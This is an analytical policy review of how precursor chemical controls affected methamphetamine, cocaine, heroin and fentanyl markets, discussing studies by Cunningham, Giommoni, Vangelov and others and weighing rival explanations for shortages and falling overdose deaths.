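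James Cunningham's team measured the results in both countries. Their most unusual measure was the chemical type of the methamphetamine that American police sent for analysis. Methamphetamine exists in two mirror-image forms, and one, d-methamphetamine, is much more potent than the other. Makers who start from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine get mostly d-methamphetamine, while those who start from the precursor phenyl-2-propanone (P2P) get an even mixture of the two forms. A fall in the share of d-methamphetamine therefore suggests that producers are running short of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The table gives the results as Giommoni and colleagues report them.

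| Date | Measure | Treatment admissions, Mexico | Treatment admissions, Texas | d-methamphetamine share of US samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | First tightening | – | – | −62% |
| November 2005 | Import limit | −12% | −11% | −41% |
| February 2006 | Distribution rules | – | – | No effect |
| March 2007 | Company closure | −56% | −48% | −27% |
| September 2007 | Prescription rule | No effect | No effect | No effect |
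| July 2008 | Ban | −15% | No effect | No effect |

The 2005 measures strongly affected the type of methamphetamine sold but had only a modest effect on people. Treatment admissions recovered after a year, and surveys found no change in the number of Americans using the drug. Giommoni suggests that the weaker product may explain why fewer people sought treatment even though just as many were using. By making each dose less dangerous, a control can reduce harm without reducing use.

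Closing the company had a much larger effect than the pharmacy laws. Besides the fall in treatment admissions, the share of Americans who reported using methamphetamine in the past year dropped by 35%, and the share who had used it in the past month by 45%. As with the American mail-order supplier in 1995, one firm seems to have handled so much of the trade that large producers could not replace it quickly. The closure also made the 2005 import limit more effective, because a limit that depends on permits does little against a company that can forge them.

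The final ban was the strictest of the six measures, but it had a smaller effect than closing a single importer. *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions* (Medical Xpress, 2010) describes Mexico as the first country in North America to ban all imports of the two precursors. Admissions fell by 15% in Mexico and stayed lower until the data end in 2009, but nothing changed in Texas or in the American samples. This is not surprising, because the earlier measures had already removed most of the supply that large producers relied on, and many of those producers had switched to P2P.

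The same contrast appears in the wider evidence. Giommoni and colleagues count both company closures they examined as effective, compared with five of ten wholesale controls and seven of 25 retail controls. Several of the effective retail controls reduced only the number of laboratories.

The size and duration of the 2007 effect call for some caution, however. Methamphetamine use had partly recovered by 2013 but was still below its earlier level in 2014. Few shortages in this literature last longer than two years, and it is hard to see how the loss of one importer could keep use down for seven. Cocaine use in the United States fell by about a third after a separate American chemical rule took effect in December 2006, three months before the closure. The Mexican government also launched a military offensive against trafficking groups that December. A general disruption of smuggling could have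 reduced the use of both drugs. Heroin and marijuana served as comparisons, and neither changed, which counts against a general disruption but does not exclude one that mainly affected cocaine and methamphetamine. Giommoni criticizes the Cunningham studies for giving too little attention to other explanations and for not explaining why similar measures had such different effects.

Mexico's measures also revived some of the production that the American laws had suppressed. Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker report that laboratories in the United States rebounded after Mexico restricted imports in 2008 and 2009. Small producers got their tablets by "smurfing", in which people buy below the legal limit at one shop after another. The logbook in each shop was a weak defence against thousands of separate purchases as long as no one compared the books. At least a dozen states have since passed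 laws on recording buyers' details.

### From ephedrine to P2P

Large Mexican producers made a more lasting change by switching to P2P, which does not come from cold medicine. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by James Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, found that the restrictions on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine had brought less potent methamphetamine to the United States. As the share of d-methamphetamine fell, the types made from P2P became more common.

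For a time the substitute was worse than the original, so the controls had some benefit even where they failed to reduce the amount on sale. But producers can refine the mixture to increase its potency, and the advantage did not last. Methamphetamine also became cheaper, which Midgette and Reuter think may help explain why cocaine use in the United States has declined so much.

P2P was itself a controlled chemical, so some producers bought the chemicals used to make it, known as pre-precursors. Giommoni and colleagues give the example of phenylacetic acid, which has legal uses and a legal market. The authorities can deal with its diversion much as they do with ephedrine's.

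The other response was to use designer precursors, which a laboratory can convert back into the controlled chemical. The first to become widespread in Europe was the P2P substitute alpha-phenylacetoacetonitrile, which the EU listed in late 2013.

### Listing one chemical or a whole family

Most precursor laws list chemicals by name, one at a time. Under the 1988 UN convention, the International Narcotics Control Board assesses a chemical and member states then vote on it in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The EU can also add chemicals to its own list. The rule is clear because companies and customs officers can look up a chemical by name, but traffickers can also see which chemicals are still legal. A chemist often needs to change only one small part of a listed molecule to get a different chemical, which then has to go through the listing procedure itself.

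Listing a family of chemicals avoids part of this problem. The law can cover every variant that shares a particular part of the molecule, including some that no one has made yet, or it can name a series of closely related chemicals in a single decision. A chemist who wants to stay outside the law then has to find a different type of molecule. That takes more skill and time, and the result may be harder to work with.

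Suppose a controlled precursor has eight close relatives and each listing takes a year. If traffickers switch to a new relative as soon as the law covers the previous one, listing the relatives separately leaves a legal substitute available for eight years. Listing the whole family at once covers all eight after the first year. The benefit depends on how many good substitutes lie outside the family. If there is an easy one, traffickers lose very little.

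Family listing also has drawbacks: a broad description can cover chemicals that ordinary companies use, and a customs officer may need a laboratory to decide whether an unfamiliar powder belongs to the family. These problems are smallest for designer precursors, which often have no legitimate use. They would be far greater for pre-precursors, many of which have large legal markets.

Lawmakers have been moving toward controlling whole families of related chemicals. After adding single chemicals in 2013 and 2020, the EU listed more in 2023 and then added series of closely related amphetamine and MDMA precursors in 2024. In March 2024 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to put two series of such chemicals under international control. China had already taken this approach to fentanyl itself in 2019, when it banned all variants of the drug. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed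 a new precursor law, partly to act faster against designer precursors.

No study in the review by Giommoni and colleagues tests family listing. The most recent measure the review covers dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common. Family listing may have slowed traffickers, but nobody has yet shown that it raised the price of a drug or reduced its use.

### What the 2026 figures show

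Traffickers worldwide relied increasingly on P2P and related chemicals between 2014 and 2021, according to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's World Drug Report 2026. After 2022, as some of those chemicals came under international control, producers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. These two made up about two thirds of all methamphetamine precursors seized worldwide in 2024.

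Methamphetamine producers' return to ephedrine shows a limit of listing chemicals, whether by name or by family. Countries had controlled ephedrine for more than thirty years, but it was still made legally for medicine, so producers could get it through the countries with the weakest checks on buyers. When new listings make P2P and its relatives harder to get, diverting ephedrine becomes worthwhile again. A country that wants to block the substitutes therefore has to keep enforcing its controls on ephedrine.

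Producers use whichever precursors are easiest to get locally, so the pattern varies by region. P2P-related chemicals dominate in Mexico and in Europe, where the Netherlands and Belgium make most of the methamphetamine for export. Producers in East and South-East Asia and in Africa mainly use ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Producers in Afghanistan relied heavily on ephedra, a plant that contains ephedrine and is hard to restrict through chemical controls because it grows wild there. More recently, they seem to have been turning to the manufactured chemicals.

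Between 2014 and 2024, methamphetamine seizures roughly tripled worldwide, while the quantity of precursors that authorities intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories they dismantled fell by 94%. UNODC attributes these two declines to larger laboratories, production moving to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of "laboratory" that no longer counts storage and packaging sites, rather than to successful controls. More police work could explain part of the rise in seizures, but a tripling is hard to reconcile with the drug becoming scarce.

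Methamphetamine seizures in North America fell between 2021 and 2024 after rising for two decades. UNODC reports that police in the United States also found fewer and fewer laboratories, and concludes that manufacture has moved to Mexico over the last twenty years. Freylejer and Orr measured the early stages of this displacement. Seizures may have fallen because the market shrank or because smugglers became better at avoiding the police.

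Mexico has recently tightened its controls again. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from NSDPI, a security research institute at the University of Virginia, finds that shipments of the relevant chemicals to Mexico fell around the time of the reforms, but warns that the trade may move elsewhere. A second NSDPI paper, *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico*, covers shipments from January 2020 to April 2026. It finds that some apparent transit hubs in the trade records were only places where companies had registered and that no cargo had passed through them, so an inspector who relied on the records alone could watch the wrong port.

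## Permanganate for cocaine and acetic anhydride for heroin

Methamphetamine makers could respond to each new control by switching chemicals, because the drug can be made from several starting materials. Cocaine and heroin makers have fewer options. They need coca or opium poppy, which ties production to the regions where those plants grow, and they depend on a few industrial chemicals that come from elsewhere. Midgette and Reuter list the wide range of substitute precursors among the reasons synthetic drugs are harder to police. If restricting a chemical can cause a lasting shortage of any drug, it should be able to do so for cocaine and heroin.

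The two most important precursor chemicals are acetic anhydride for heroin and potassium permanganate for cocaine. Permanganate gives cocaine the white, crystalline look that buyers expect.

### What the 1989 act did

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which first controlled bulk ephedrine, also covered acetic anhydride, potassium permanganate and several solvents. James Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan estimated its effect on heroin in a 2013 paper and on cocaine in a 2015 paper, using the same kind of time series analysis they used for methamphetamine. The table gives their results for all the American rules on chemicals used to make the two drugs.

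| Rule | Drug | Price | Purity | Amount seized | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 act | Heroin | +93% | −40% | −27% | 2–5 years |
| 1989 act | Cocaine | +36% | −4% | −28% | 1–2 years |
| 1992, two common acids | Cocaine | No effect | No effect | −29% | – |
| 1995, a further solvent | Cocaine | +25% | No effect | No effect | – |
| 2005, acetic anhydride mixtures | Heroin | No effect | No effect | No effect | – |
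| 2006, sodium permanganate | Cocaine | +100% | −35% | −22% | No recovery by April 2011 |

The heroin result for 1989 is more convincing than the cocaine result, even though the heroin study had no comparison drug. The Colombian and American offensive against cocaine traffickers began in the same months as the act and could have raised the price of cocaine on its own. The offensive is a much less plausible explanation for the near doubling of the price of heroin, which then came mainly from Mexico and Southeast Asia. The Cunningham team concluded that the act had probably reduced production in those regions.

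Cocaine recovered in one to two years, about as fast as methamphetamine did after the 1995 shortage, so having few substitutes did not delay the recovery much. This may be because the act controlled potassium permanganate but not sodium permanganate, which serves the same purpose. Nobody knows when cocaine makers first used sodium permanganate.

The 1992 and 1995 rules each moved only one of the three measures, which is weak evidence of a shortage. At the usual 5% threshold, a rule with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to move at least one of three independent measures (1 − 0.95³). The 1995 rule was also narrow, covering only large shipments to other Western Hemisphere countries except Canada. Giommoni and colleagues count both rules as ineffective.

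### The 2005 rule on mixtures

The 1989 act exempted mixtures, meaning products that combine a listed chemical with unlisted ones. This left traffickers an unregulated source, according to the DEA's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures* (2004). Congress ended the blanket exemption in the 1993 act, but in practice mixtures stayed uncontrolled until the DEA decided which ones to exempt. The agency proposed a rule in October 1994 and withdrew it within two months after companies objected. It tried again in 1998, and the final rule took effect on January 14, 2005, more than fifteen years after the 1989 act created the exemption.

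The rule set a concentration limit for each of 27 chemicals, including acetic anhydride. The DEA would treat a mixture above the limit like the chemical itself. Finished paints and coatings stayed exempt because their other ingredients make them useless to traffickers.

The heroin market did not react, probably because manufacturers seldom put acetic anhydride into commercial mixtures at the time, so heroin makers lost nothing they had been using. The Cunningham team suggested that the rule might still have helped by preventing later misuse of mixtures. That is hard to test, because the market would show no change whether the rule blocked a future substitute or blocked nothing.

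The rule would have mattered later only if heroin makers had lost their usual source of acetic anhydride and then found mixtures easier to get than anything else. There is little sign that this happened. Bloomberg's *U.S. Company Stops Sale of Chemical Used in Mexico Heroin Supply Chain* (2020) reports that the American company Avantor sold acetic anhydride across Mexico until September 2020, and stopped only after Bloomberg reporters had found that it was easy to divert to heroin production. Makers who could get the chemical that way had no reason to use mixtures.

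Heroin also became more plentiful while the rule was in force. According to the DEA's *National Heroin Threat Assessment Summary* (2015), availability, use and deaths had all risen since 2007, and 8,620 Americans died of heroin-related overdoses in 2013, nearly three times as many as in 2010. Some of the increase came from demand, as people who misused prescription drugs took up heroin, but a shortage of acetic anhydride was clearly not limiting the market.

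Still, traffickers sometimes use mixtures. While preparing the rule, the DEA learned that methamphetamine makers were using iodine mixtures weaker than its proposed limit, and it held that limit back for a separate rule. Adding acetic anhydride to a list of 26 other chemicals probably added very little burden, so the precaution may have been reasonable, but evidence that it prevented any heroin production is lacking.

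### The 2006 rule on sodium permanganate

The DEA had better evidence that cocaine makers would use sodium permanganate. Colombian authorities had seized 1,400 kilograms of it in 1997, 236 in 1998 and 404 in 1999, according to the rule published in the Federal Register (2006). The agency acted when the supply was about to grow. The world's largest producer of potassium permanganate, an American company, had told the DEA that it was moving production toward the sodium version, which dissolves better in water and suits many industrial uses. Without a new rule, the company would have been replacing a controlled chemical with an uncontrolled equivalent.

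The company supported the control and asked for the same rules that applied to potassium permanganate. The DEA proposed them in March 2005, and they took effect on December 18, 2006. Suppliers had to record larger sales, report suspicious orders and notify the DEA before importing or exporting 500 kilograms or more in a month. Factories and water treatment plants that only used the chemical had no new duties.

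This was a light control that required no licence and did not cap how much a company could sell. The Federal Register text states several times that the rule did not require distributors to register with the DEA, although Giommoni describes registration as mandatory.

The measured effects were still large. The price of cocaine doubled and its purity fell by about a third. In a second paper, the Cunningham team found that the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32% and the number of past-month users by 29%, with little or no recovery over eight years of data. The University of Florida's *Federal Law Regulating a Chemical Needed to Make Cocaine Helps Protect Mothers* (2017) describes a study by Delcher and others in which cocaine-related hospital stays among new mothers and infants fell almost immediately, with almost no rebound over seven years of data.

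Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the rule had such a strong effect because American production and exports of sodium permanganate had surged in the early 2000s. On this account, cocaine makers had come to depend on the substitute, and the rule cut off their supply when potassium permanganate was already controlled.

The three studies agree closely, and together they make a strong case that cocaine became scarce in the United States and that people used less of it. They are not three separate tests of whether the intervention caused the scarcity, because each one takes December 2006 as the date of the intervention and looks for a change after it. If something else caused the scarcity around the same time, all three would have found the same thing.

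### Did the rule cause the shortage?

Jonathan Caulkins, who had questioned some of the methamphetamine findings with Reuter in 2003, asked in the title of his commentary on the 2015 cocaine paper whether the result was a "miracle from a black box". According to Giommoni, Caulkins called the paper the "most significant drug policy paper of this century" and added that if it was not, it must be wrong. The result would be so significant because, if a modest reporting rule can double the price of cocaine for years without sending anyone to prison, governments have been neglecting one of their cheapest tools.

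The evidence can fairly be called a "black box." The researchers observed an American regulation and American prices, purity and use, but not how much permanganate reached Colombian laboratories before and after the rule, whether laboratories ran short, or whether they produced less.

**Timing.** Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a coca field in Colombia to an American street, according to the chemical dating studies that Giommoni cites. A chemical shortage should therefore take a while to affect users, yet the Cunningham team found an immediate effect. They argued that cocaine makers kept no stockpiles of the chemical. This explains a quick fall in production, but the cocaine already on its way north would still have had to run out. Dealers might have raised prices and diluted their stock as soon as they heard of trouble in Colombia, but they would have had to be very well informed.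 Anyone following the rulemaking also had 21 months between the proposal and the effective date to stock up.

The statistics may not date the price jump as precisely as they appear to. The price series ran to April 2011, 52 months after the rule. If the jump really came six months after the rule, a simple comparison of average prices before and after December 2006 would still show 46/52, or 88%, of it as an effect of the rule. The Cunningham team's models are more sensitive to the exact month, but a price change in the first half of 2007 that had some other cause could still look like an effect of the rule.

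The American company told the DEA that it knew of a sodium permanganate manufacturer in Germany, more than one in China and at least nine suppliers in other countries. An American rule could not stop a buyer in Colombia from ordering from them, although other governments might have acted on such orders. Cocaine makers might also have gone back to diverting potassium permanganate, which 22 countries were cooperating to monitor. The best argument for the rule is that if most of the diverted chemical came from one American producer, and that producer screened its customers carefully after 2006, a small legal change could have removed a large share of the supply. This is plausible because methamphetamine shortages followed the closing of a single supplier in 1995 and in 2007. But no one has shown that cocaine makers depended on this company to the same extent.

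Juan Manuel Santos became Colombia's defence minister in July 2006, five months before the rule took effect. The government then shifted its emphasis from destroying coca plants to seizing cocaine and shutting down traffickers' laboratories and routes. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%. Giommoni criticizes the Cunningham team for dismissing the new approach too quickly, citing the economist Daniel Mejía, who judged it more effective and better value than the old one.

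The comparison with heroin and marijuana is evidence against a general disruption, such as the Mexican offensive of December 2006, but not against Colombian interdiction. That interdiction targeted cocaine specifically, so, like the chemical rule, it would not have affected the other two drugs. It also began before the rule, so its effects had more time to reach American streets. However, interdiction built up over three years and should have produced a gradual shortage, while the Cunningham team found a sudden one.

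Colombia's coca fields shrank from about 168,000 hectares in 2000 to 48,000 in 2013, according to economists quoted in WBHM's *The record-breaking cocaine boom*, and cocaine became much scarcer in the United States. This decline was too slow to explain a jump in price within a few months, but it could explain why the price stayed high. Drug makers who lose one chemical normally find another source within a year or two, as cocaine makers seem to have done after 1989, so it would be unusual for a control alone to keep working for eight years. The long shortage is easier to explain if the rule or the interdiction campaign started it and the shrinking crop prolonged it.

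Later events fit that reading. Coca cultivation surged again from about 2015, after Colombia had stopped spraying coca from the air and then signed a peace agreement. Sodium permanganate is still on the US list of controlled chemicals in the current eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, so the new boom happened with the control in place. Cocaine makers may have found other ways to get permanganate by then, in which case the control could have worked for several years and then lost its effect. Either way, it did not permanently cap production.

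Cocaine use began rising at about the same time. In 2014–2015, 4.98% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had used cocaine in the past year, up from 4.51% in 2013–2014, according to SAMHSA, the US agency behind the national drug survey. Cocaine takes too long to reach the street for coca planted in 2015 to have caused this rise. The market was therefore already recovering, and the end of the shortage needs explaining as well as its beginning.

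The evidence supports a smaller claim than the 2015 paper makes. Closing off a near-perfect substitute while its production was growing probably made cocaine harder to produce, and may have contributed to the shortage. But the rule could account for the whole doubling in price and eight years of lower use only if the Colombian campaign and the shrinking coca crop had almost no effect.

### How to settle the dispute

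To check the results, Caulkins proposed that other researchers reproduce them, test them on data from other countries, and collect different kinds of evidence, such as interviews. Giommoni added that researchers should register their methods in advance in future studies.

The price and purity results are harder to reproduce than they should be because they come from STRIDE, the DEA's database of drug price and purity, which outside researchers can no longer access. Midgette and Reuter call restoring that access an easy first step for the government.

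Laboratory analysis might also help, as it did for Mexico's controls, where the falling share of d-methamphetamine linked the change in the market to a change in production. None of the cocaine studies in the two reviews has an equivalent measure. Chemical signs of a permanganate shortage in cocaine seized in 2007 would be far better evidence than another series of prices.

Data from other importing countries would test some of the explanations against each other, because each of them predicts a different pattern:

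| Explanation | United States | Other countries that buy Colombian cocaine | Countries supplied from Peru and Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium permanganate rule | Shortage from early 2007 | Shortage at about the same time | Shortage, if producers there used the same chemical source |
| Colombian interdiction | Growing shortage | Growing shortage | Little change |
| Mexican offensive | Shortage | No shortage | No shortage |
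| Shrinking Colombian crop | Gradual shortage | Gradual shortage | Little change |

If European buyers of Colombian cocaine saw no shortage, that would be strong evidence against the chemical explanation, since a Colombian laboratory short of permanganate makes less cocaine for every customer. A shortage in Europe would count against the Mexican offensive as the cause, but it would not separate the chemical rule from Colombian interdiction. Countries supplied from Peru and Bolivia are more useful for separating those two, because a worldwide permanganate shortage would have affected laboratories there, but Colombian soldiers could not have raided them.

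Even this comparison could mislead, because traffickers who could not get enough cocaine in Colombia might have bought it in Peru. That would have raised prices in countries that Peru normally supplied and made a Colombian problem look worldwide. The timing of the increase would then matter more than its size. Every study of cocaine and heroin chemicals that Giommoni and colleagues found used American data, so none of them made this comparison.

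## Fentanyl precursors and the shortage that began in 2023

American overdose deaths had risen for some forty years before they began to fall sharply in 2023. Several drug-market researchers think a shortage of fentanyl precursors was a major reason. They include Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, who had questioned some of the earlier claims for chemical controls. A shortage is surprising because fentanyl makers should be harder to stop with chemical controls than cocaine or heroin makers. Fentanyl is a fully synthetic opioid, many times stronger than heroin, so its makers need no crop and can start from a wide range of chemicals.

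### The move to Mexico

The fentanyl that began spreading through the United States around 2015 at first came directly from China, according to the University of Maryland's *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* In response, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs placed the first two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, and China banned all variants of fentanyl as a class in 2019, as it had agreed to do in 2018.

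The class ban did not cover precursors, and it displaced fentanyl production to Mexico. Criminal groups there bought precursors from Chinese companies and made the drug in secret laboratories, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies counternarcotics at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate committee that many of these precursors had legal uses and were on no control list, and that Chinese brokers knowingly sold them to the Mexican groups.

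From late 2021 to June 2023, nearly 10,000 Americans a month died of overdoses, according to *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026). The number then dropped, and within about two years deaths involving fentanyl had halved.

### Signs of a shortage

In January 2026, *Science* published *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* by Kasey Vangelov, Keith Humphreys, Caulkins, Harold Pollack, Bryce Pardo and Reuter. A supply shock is a sudden event that changes how much of a product is available. Australia had a precedent in the early 2000s, when a heroin shortage cut opioid overdose deaths by 60% (Petrova, 2026, *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*).

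The Vangelov team put the peak in US deaths from synthetic opioids at about 76,000 a year in 2023, and found that the rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. Liu (2026) gave a House committee calendar-year totals of 72,776 for 2023 and 47,735 for 2024, a fall of 34%. The Vangelov team's higher figure probably covers a different 12-month period.

As in the methamphetamine shortage of 1995, dealers seem to have diluted the drug. The average purity of the fentanyl powder that the DEA tested rose during 2022, reached about 25% in 2023 and fell to about 11% by the end of 2024. Pills also became weaker.

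However, the DEA's samples do not consistently represent what people buy. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) points out that in 2023 and 2024 the agency's laboratories concentrated on seizures of 800 grams or more, which are usually purer than street doses. This could have exaggerated the peak and therefore the fall.

Urine tests are a useful check because police sampling cannot affect them. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026) report in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* that fentanyl concentrations among patients in addiction treatment in the West fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, concentrations were 34% lower than in early 2023 in the Midwest, 38% lower in the Northeast and 65% lower in the South. The tests cannot show whether patients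 were taking a weaker drug or less of it, but either way their exposure fell.

Police laboratories received 37% fewer fentanyl samples in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023. Hille reported in *Fentanyl pipeline snapped* that DEA seizures fell from 29,000 kilograms in 2023 to 23,000 in 2024. Vangelov and colleagues argued that fentanyl was too high a political priority for police to have eased off, so there was most likely less of it to seize.

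The estimated effect on deaths is much smaller when based on a related measure, fentanyl's share of all drug seizures. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* reports that this share fell from 28.8% in the winter of 2022 to 23.2% in the fall of 2024, a decline associated with around 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the total fall in deaths. But the measure does not reflect how strong the drug is, so it would miss most of the benefit of dilution.

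The researchers also counted complaints about shortages on Reddit, a discussion site with forums for drug users. An earlier conference abstract, *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, gives figures for one of these forums. The word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1%) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (3.6%) between July 2023 and October 2024, even though moderators banned posts about shortages for part of the second period. These posts are the best evidence of when the shortage began, because users could report it without waiting for laboratory results. However, people who post on Reddit are not typical fentanyl users, and one complaint can prompt others.

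Canadian traffickers mostly import precursors and make fentanyl themselves, so neither fighting between Mexican cartels nor enforcement on the US border should have affected them much. Yet opioid deaths in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, along with ambulance calls and hospital admissions. Canadian laboratories also found dealers replacing fentanyl with close chemical relatives, which would make sense if fentanyl itself was scarce. The Canadian and US markets shared a source of precursors, China.

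The comparison looks less clear within Canada. In Toronto, opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, but fentanyl purity stayed high until early 2024, according to Dasgupta and colleagues. A later shortage cannot have started the decline in deaths there, though it may have steepened it.

### Did China cause the shortage?

Vangelov and colleagues claimed that fentanyl had become scarce and, with less confidence, that Chinese action against precursor sellers was probably the reason. Reuter, in Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026), said only that "we thought we could make a case."

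After Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart cooperation on drugs, China arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict about 55 more synthetic substances. The Chinese embassy in Washington says that 286 companies were closed between October 2023 and August 2025, more than 500 were ordered to delete sales information, and about 160,000 advertisements were removed. The DEA reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling to foreign customers and that many fentanyl makers in Mexico were having trouble getting key precursors.

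The main objection is that deaths began to fall in mid-2023, months before the agreement. Humphreys suggested that China might have started its crackdown before announcing it. Felbab-Brown doubts this. Relations between the two governments were tense at the time, and she argues that Beijing would have publicised any enforcement. She had told the Senate that China refused counternarcotics cooperation for more than two years before November 2023. There is no public record of an earlier crackdown, so Humphreys's suggestion remains a guess.

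The purity figures fit a later start better. Dasgupta and colleagues read the monthly values off the DEA's published graph and found that purity was 25.8% in September 2023 and 24.7% in October, then fell to 11.2% by September 2024. The steep decline therefore began at about the time of the agreement, so Chinese enforcement explains the falling purity of 2024 better than it explains the first drop in deaths. The Reddit complaints, which began in July 2023, are evidence for an earlier shortage, and the DEA's emphasis on large seizures may have hidden its first signs. The data are too poor to settle whether the shortage began before the agreement.

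### Testing the shortage region by region

Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the four main US regions. They objected to the original correlation between purity and deaths (r = 0.37) because two series that both rise and then fall will be correlated whatever their causes. They found that overdose deaths correlated more strongly with inflation (r = 0.63) and consumer sentiment (r = −0.73), neither of which should affect fentanyl deaths.

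Their remedy was to remove the predictable part of each series before comparing them. With p<sub>t</sub> as purity in month t, m<sub>t</sub> as the monthly death rate per 100,000 people and Δ as the change from the previous month, the method is:

p′<sub>t</sub> = Δp<sub>t</sub> − φΔp<sub>t−1</sub>

m′<sub>t</sub> = Δm<sub>t</sub> − φΔm<sub>t−1</sub>

m′<sub>t</sub> = a + g·p′<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

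The number φ measures how far one month's change in purity carries over into the next, so p′<sub>t</sub> is the part of the change not predictable from the past. Applying the same filter to deaths gives m′<sub>t</sub>. The constant is a, the random error is e<sub>t</sub>, and the gain g is the change in the death rate that goes with a one-point change in purity. If purity drives deaths, g should be positive both when purity rises and when it falls.

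While purity doubled, between July 2022 and September 2023, g was close to zero in three regions, and deaths fell in all three. Deaths rose only in the West. While purity fell, deaths dropped by nearly half in every region, and g was clearly positive in the Northeast and the Midwest. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures. In the Northeast, for example, purity fell by 13.5 points and g was 0.027, which implies a drop of 0.36 deaths per 100,000 (13.5 × 0.027). The actual drop was 1.02.

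| Region | Change in death rate while purity rose | Change in death rate while purity fell | Share of the second fall that purity would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% | 36% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% | 38% |
| South | −15% | −47% | 19% |
| West | +9% | −44% | 38% |

Dasgupta and colleagues would not accept the last column as a causal estimate. They think the link in the second period reflects a general recovery after the pandemic, and the gains for the South and West could easily be due to chance. But the calculation shows that, by their own figures, weaker fentanyl could account for a fair part of the decline, though not all of it.

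The null result for the first period is also weak evidence, because it rests on 15 months of data. The estimate for the Northeast was 0.008, with a standard error of 0.031. That uncertainty is wide enough to include the average effect of 0.072 in British Columbia, where researchers had local purity measurements from services that test drugs for users. Even there, the effect varied widely between districts.

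A shortage alone makes it harder to explain when deaths peaked. Deaths peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 in 2021 and in 20 more before mid-2023, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). Midgette and Reuter reply that the downturn of 2023 accelerated the decline in states already past their peak and reversed the trend in states where deaths were still rising. The table supports them, because deaths fell almost equally in the same year in four regions with very different histories. Local causes probably started the decline in much of the country, and something national then made it steeper.

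### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

Midgette and Reuter examined several other explanations for the fall in deaths, beginning with naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses and went on sale without a prescription in 2023. An early study found that only about 9% of pharmacies stocked it. If more bystanders had been rescuing people, ambulance crews should have found more patients who had already received the drug. The share of such patients rose only from 16% to 20%, mostly because of better record-keeping, while ambulance calls involving naloxone fell by 25% to 30%. Canada made naloxone available in 2016, but deaths there fell only seven years later. The ambulance figures miss people revived at home by friends who never call for help, so they may understate naloxone's contribution.

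Treatment also changed too little to explain the fall. In January 2023 Congress abolished the special licence doctors needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed.

Deaths may also have fallen because fewer people remained at risk. About 403,000 people died of fentanyl-related overdoses between 2015 and 2023, and fewer young people may be starting to use opioids. *Structural Drivers of the Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths in the US* presents a model in which a shrinking population at risk and a levelling death rate produce the decline. The Cato Institute's *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* raises the possibility that the pandemic killed many of the most vulnerable users early.

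The speed of the fall in deaths is a problem for this account. The official survey counted 816,000 fentanyl users in 2023, which Midgette and Reuter consider far too low because many people take fentanyl without knowing it. Even by that count, only about 9% of users died in a year. For a smaller population alone to cut deaths by a third, about a third of users would have had to die or stop, unless those who died had been at much higher risk than the rest. New York City was also hit early, but its drug deaths doubled from 1,497 in 2019 to 3,026 in 2022.

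Changes in the drugs may have made users more careful. The share of fentanyl powder containing xylazine, a veterinary sedative that can cause severe skin wounds, rose from about 20% to almost 40% in the two years from early 2022. In interviews in two Midwestern cities, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, taking the drug differently or stopping. Xylazine spread from east to west, as did the fall in deaths. Midgette and Reuter think xylazine may have been an important contributor to that fall, but most of the evidence is from interviews.

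Overdose deaths that did not involve fentanyl serve as a comparison, as marijuana did in the methamphetamine studies. They stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year from 2018, even when fentanyl deaths halved. This is evidence against a general post-pandemic recovery as the main cause of the decline in fentanyl deaths. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that deaths involving stimulants fell too, but many of those people had also taken fentanyl, so a fentanyl shortage would have reduced both totals. The comparison cannot show whether fentanyl deaths fell because the drug became scarcer or because users became more careful.

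The evidence for the shortage is good, but how much it contributed to the fall in deaths is uncertain. Midgette and Reuter themselves expect that supply, users' behaviour and community programmes all played a part.

### Deaths and supply in 2025 and 2026

Overdose deaths kept falling in 2025, when about 70,000 Americans died, 14% fewer than the year before, according to PBS's *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025, but some worry about policy* (2026). The estimated total for the 12 months to April 2026 was 66,937, compared with 112,418 for the 12 months to August 2023. The decline slowed for a time after mid-2024, which Reuter and his colleagues took as a possible sign that producers had found other sources of precursors. Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) found that it sped up again from August 2025 to February 2026, which they interpreted as part of a broad trend rather than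 the result of a new shortage.

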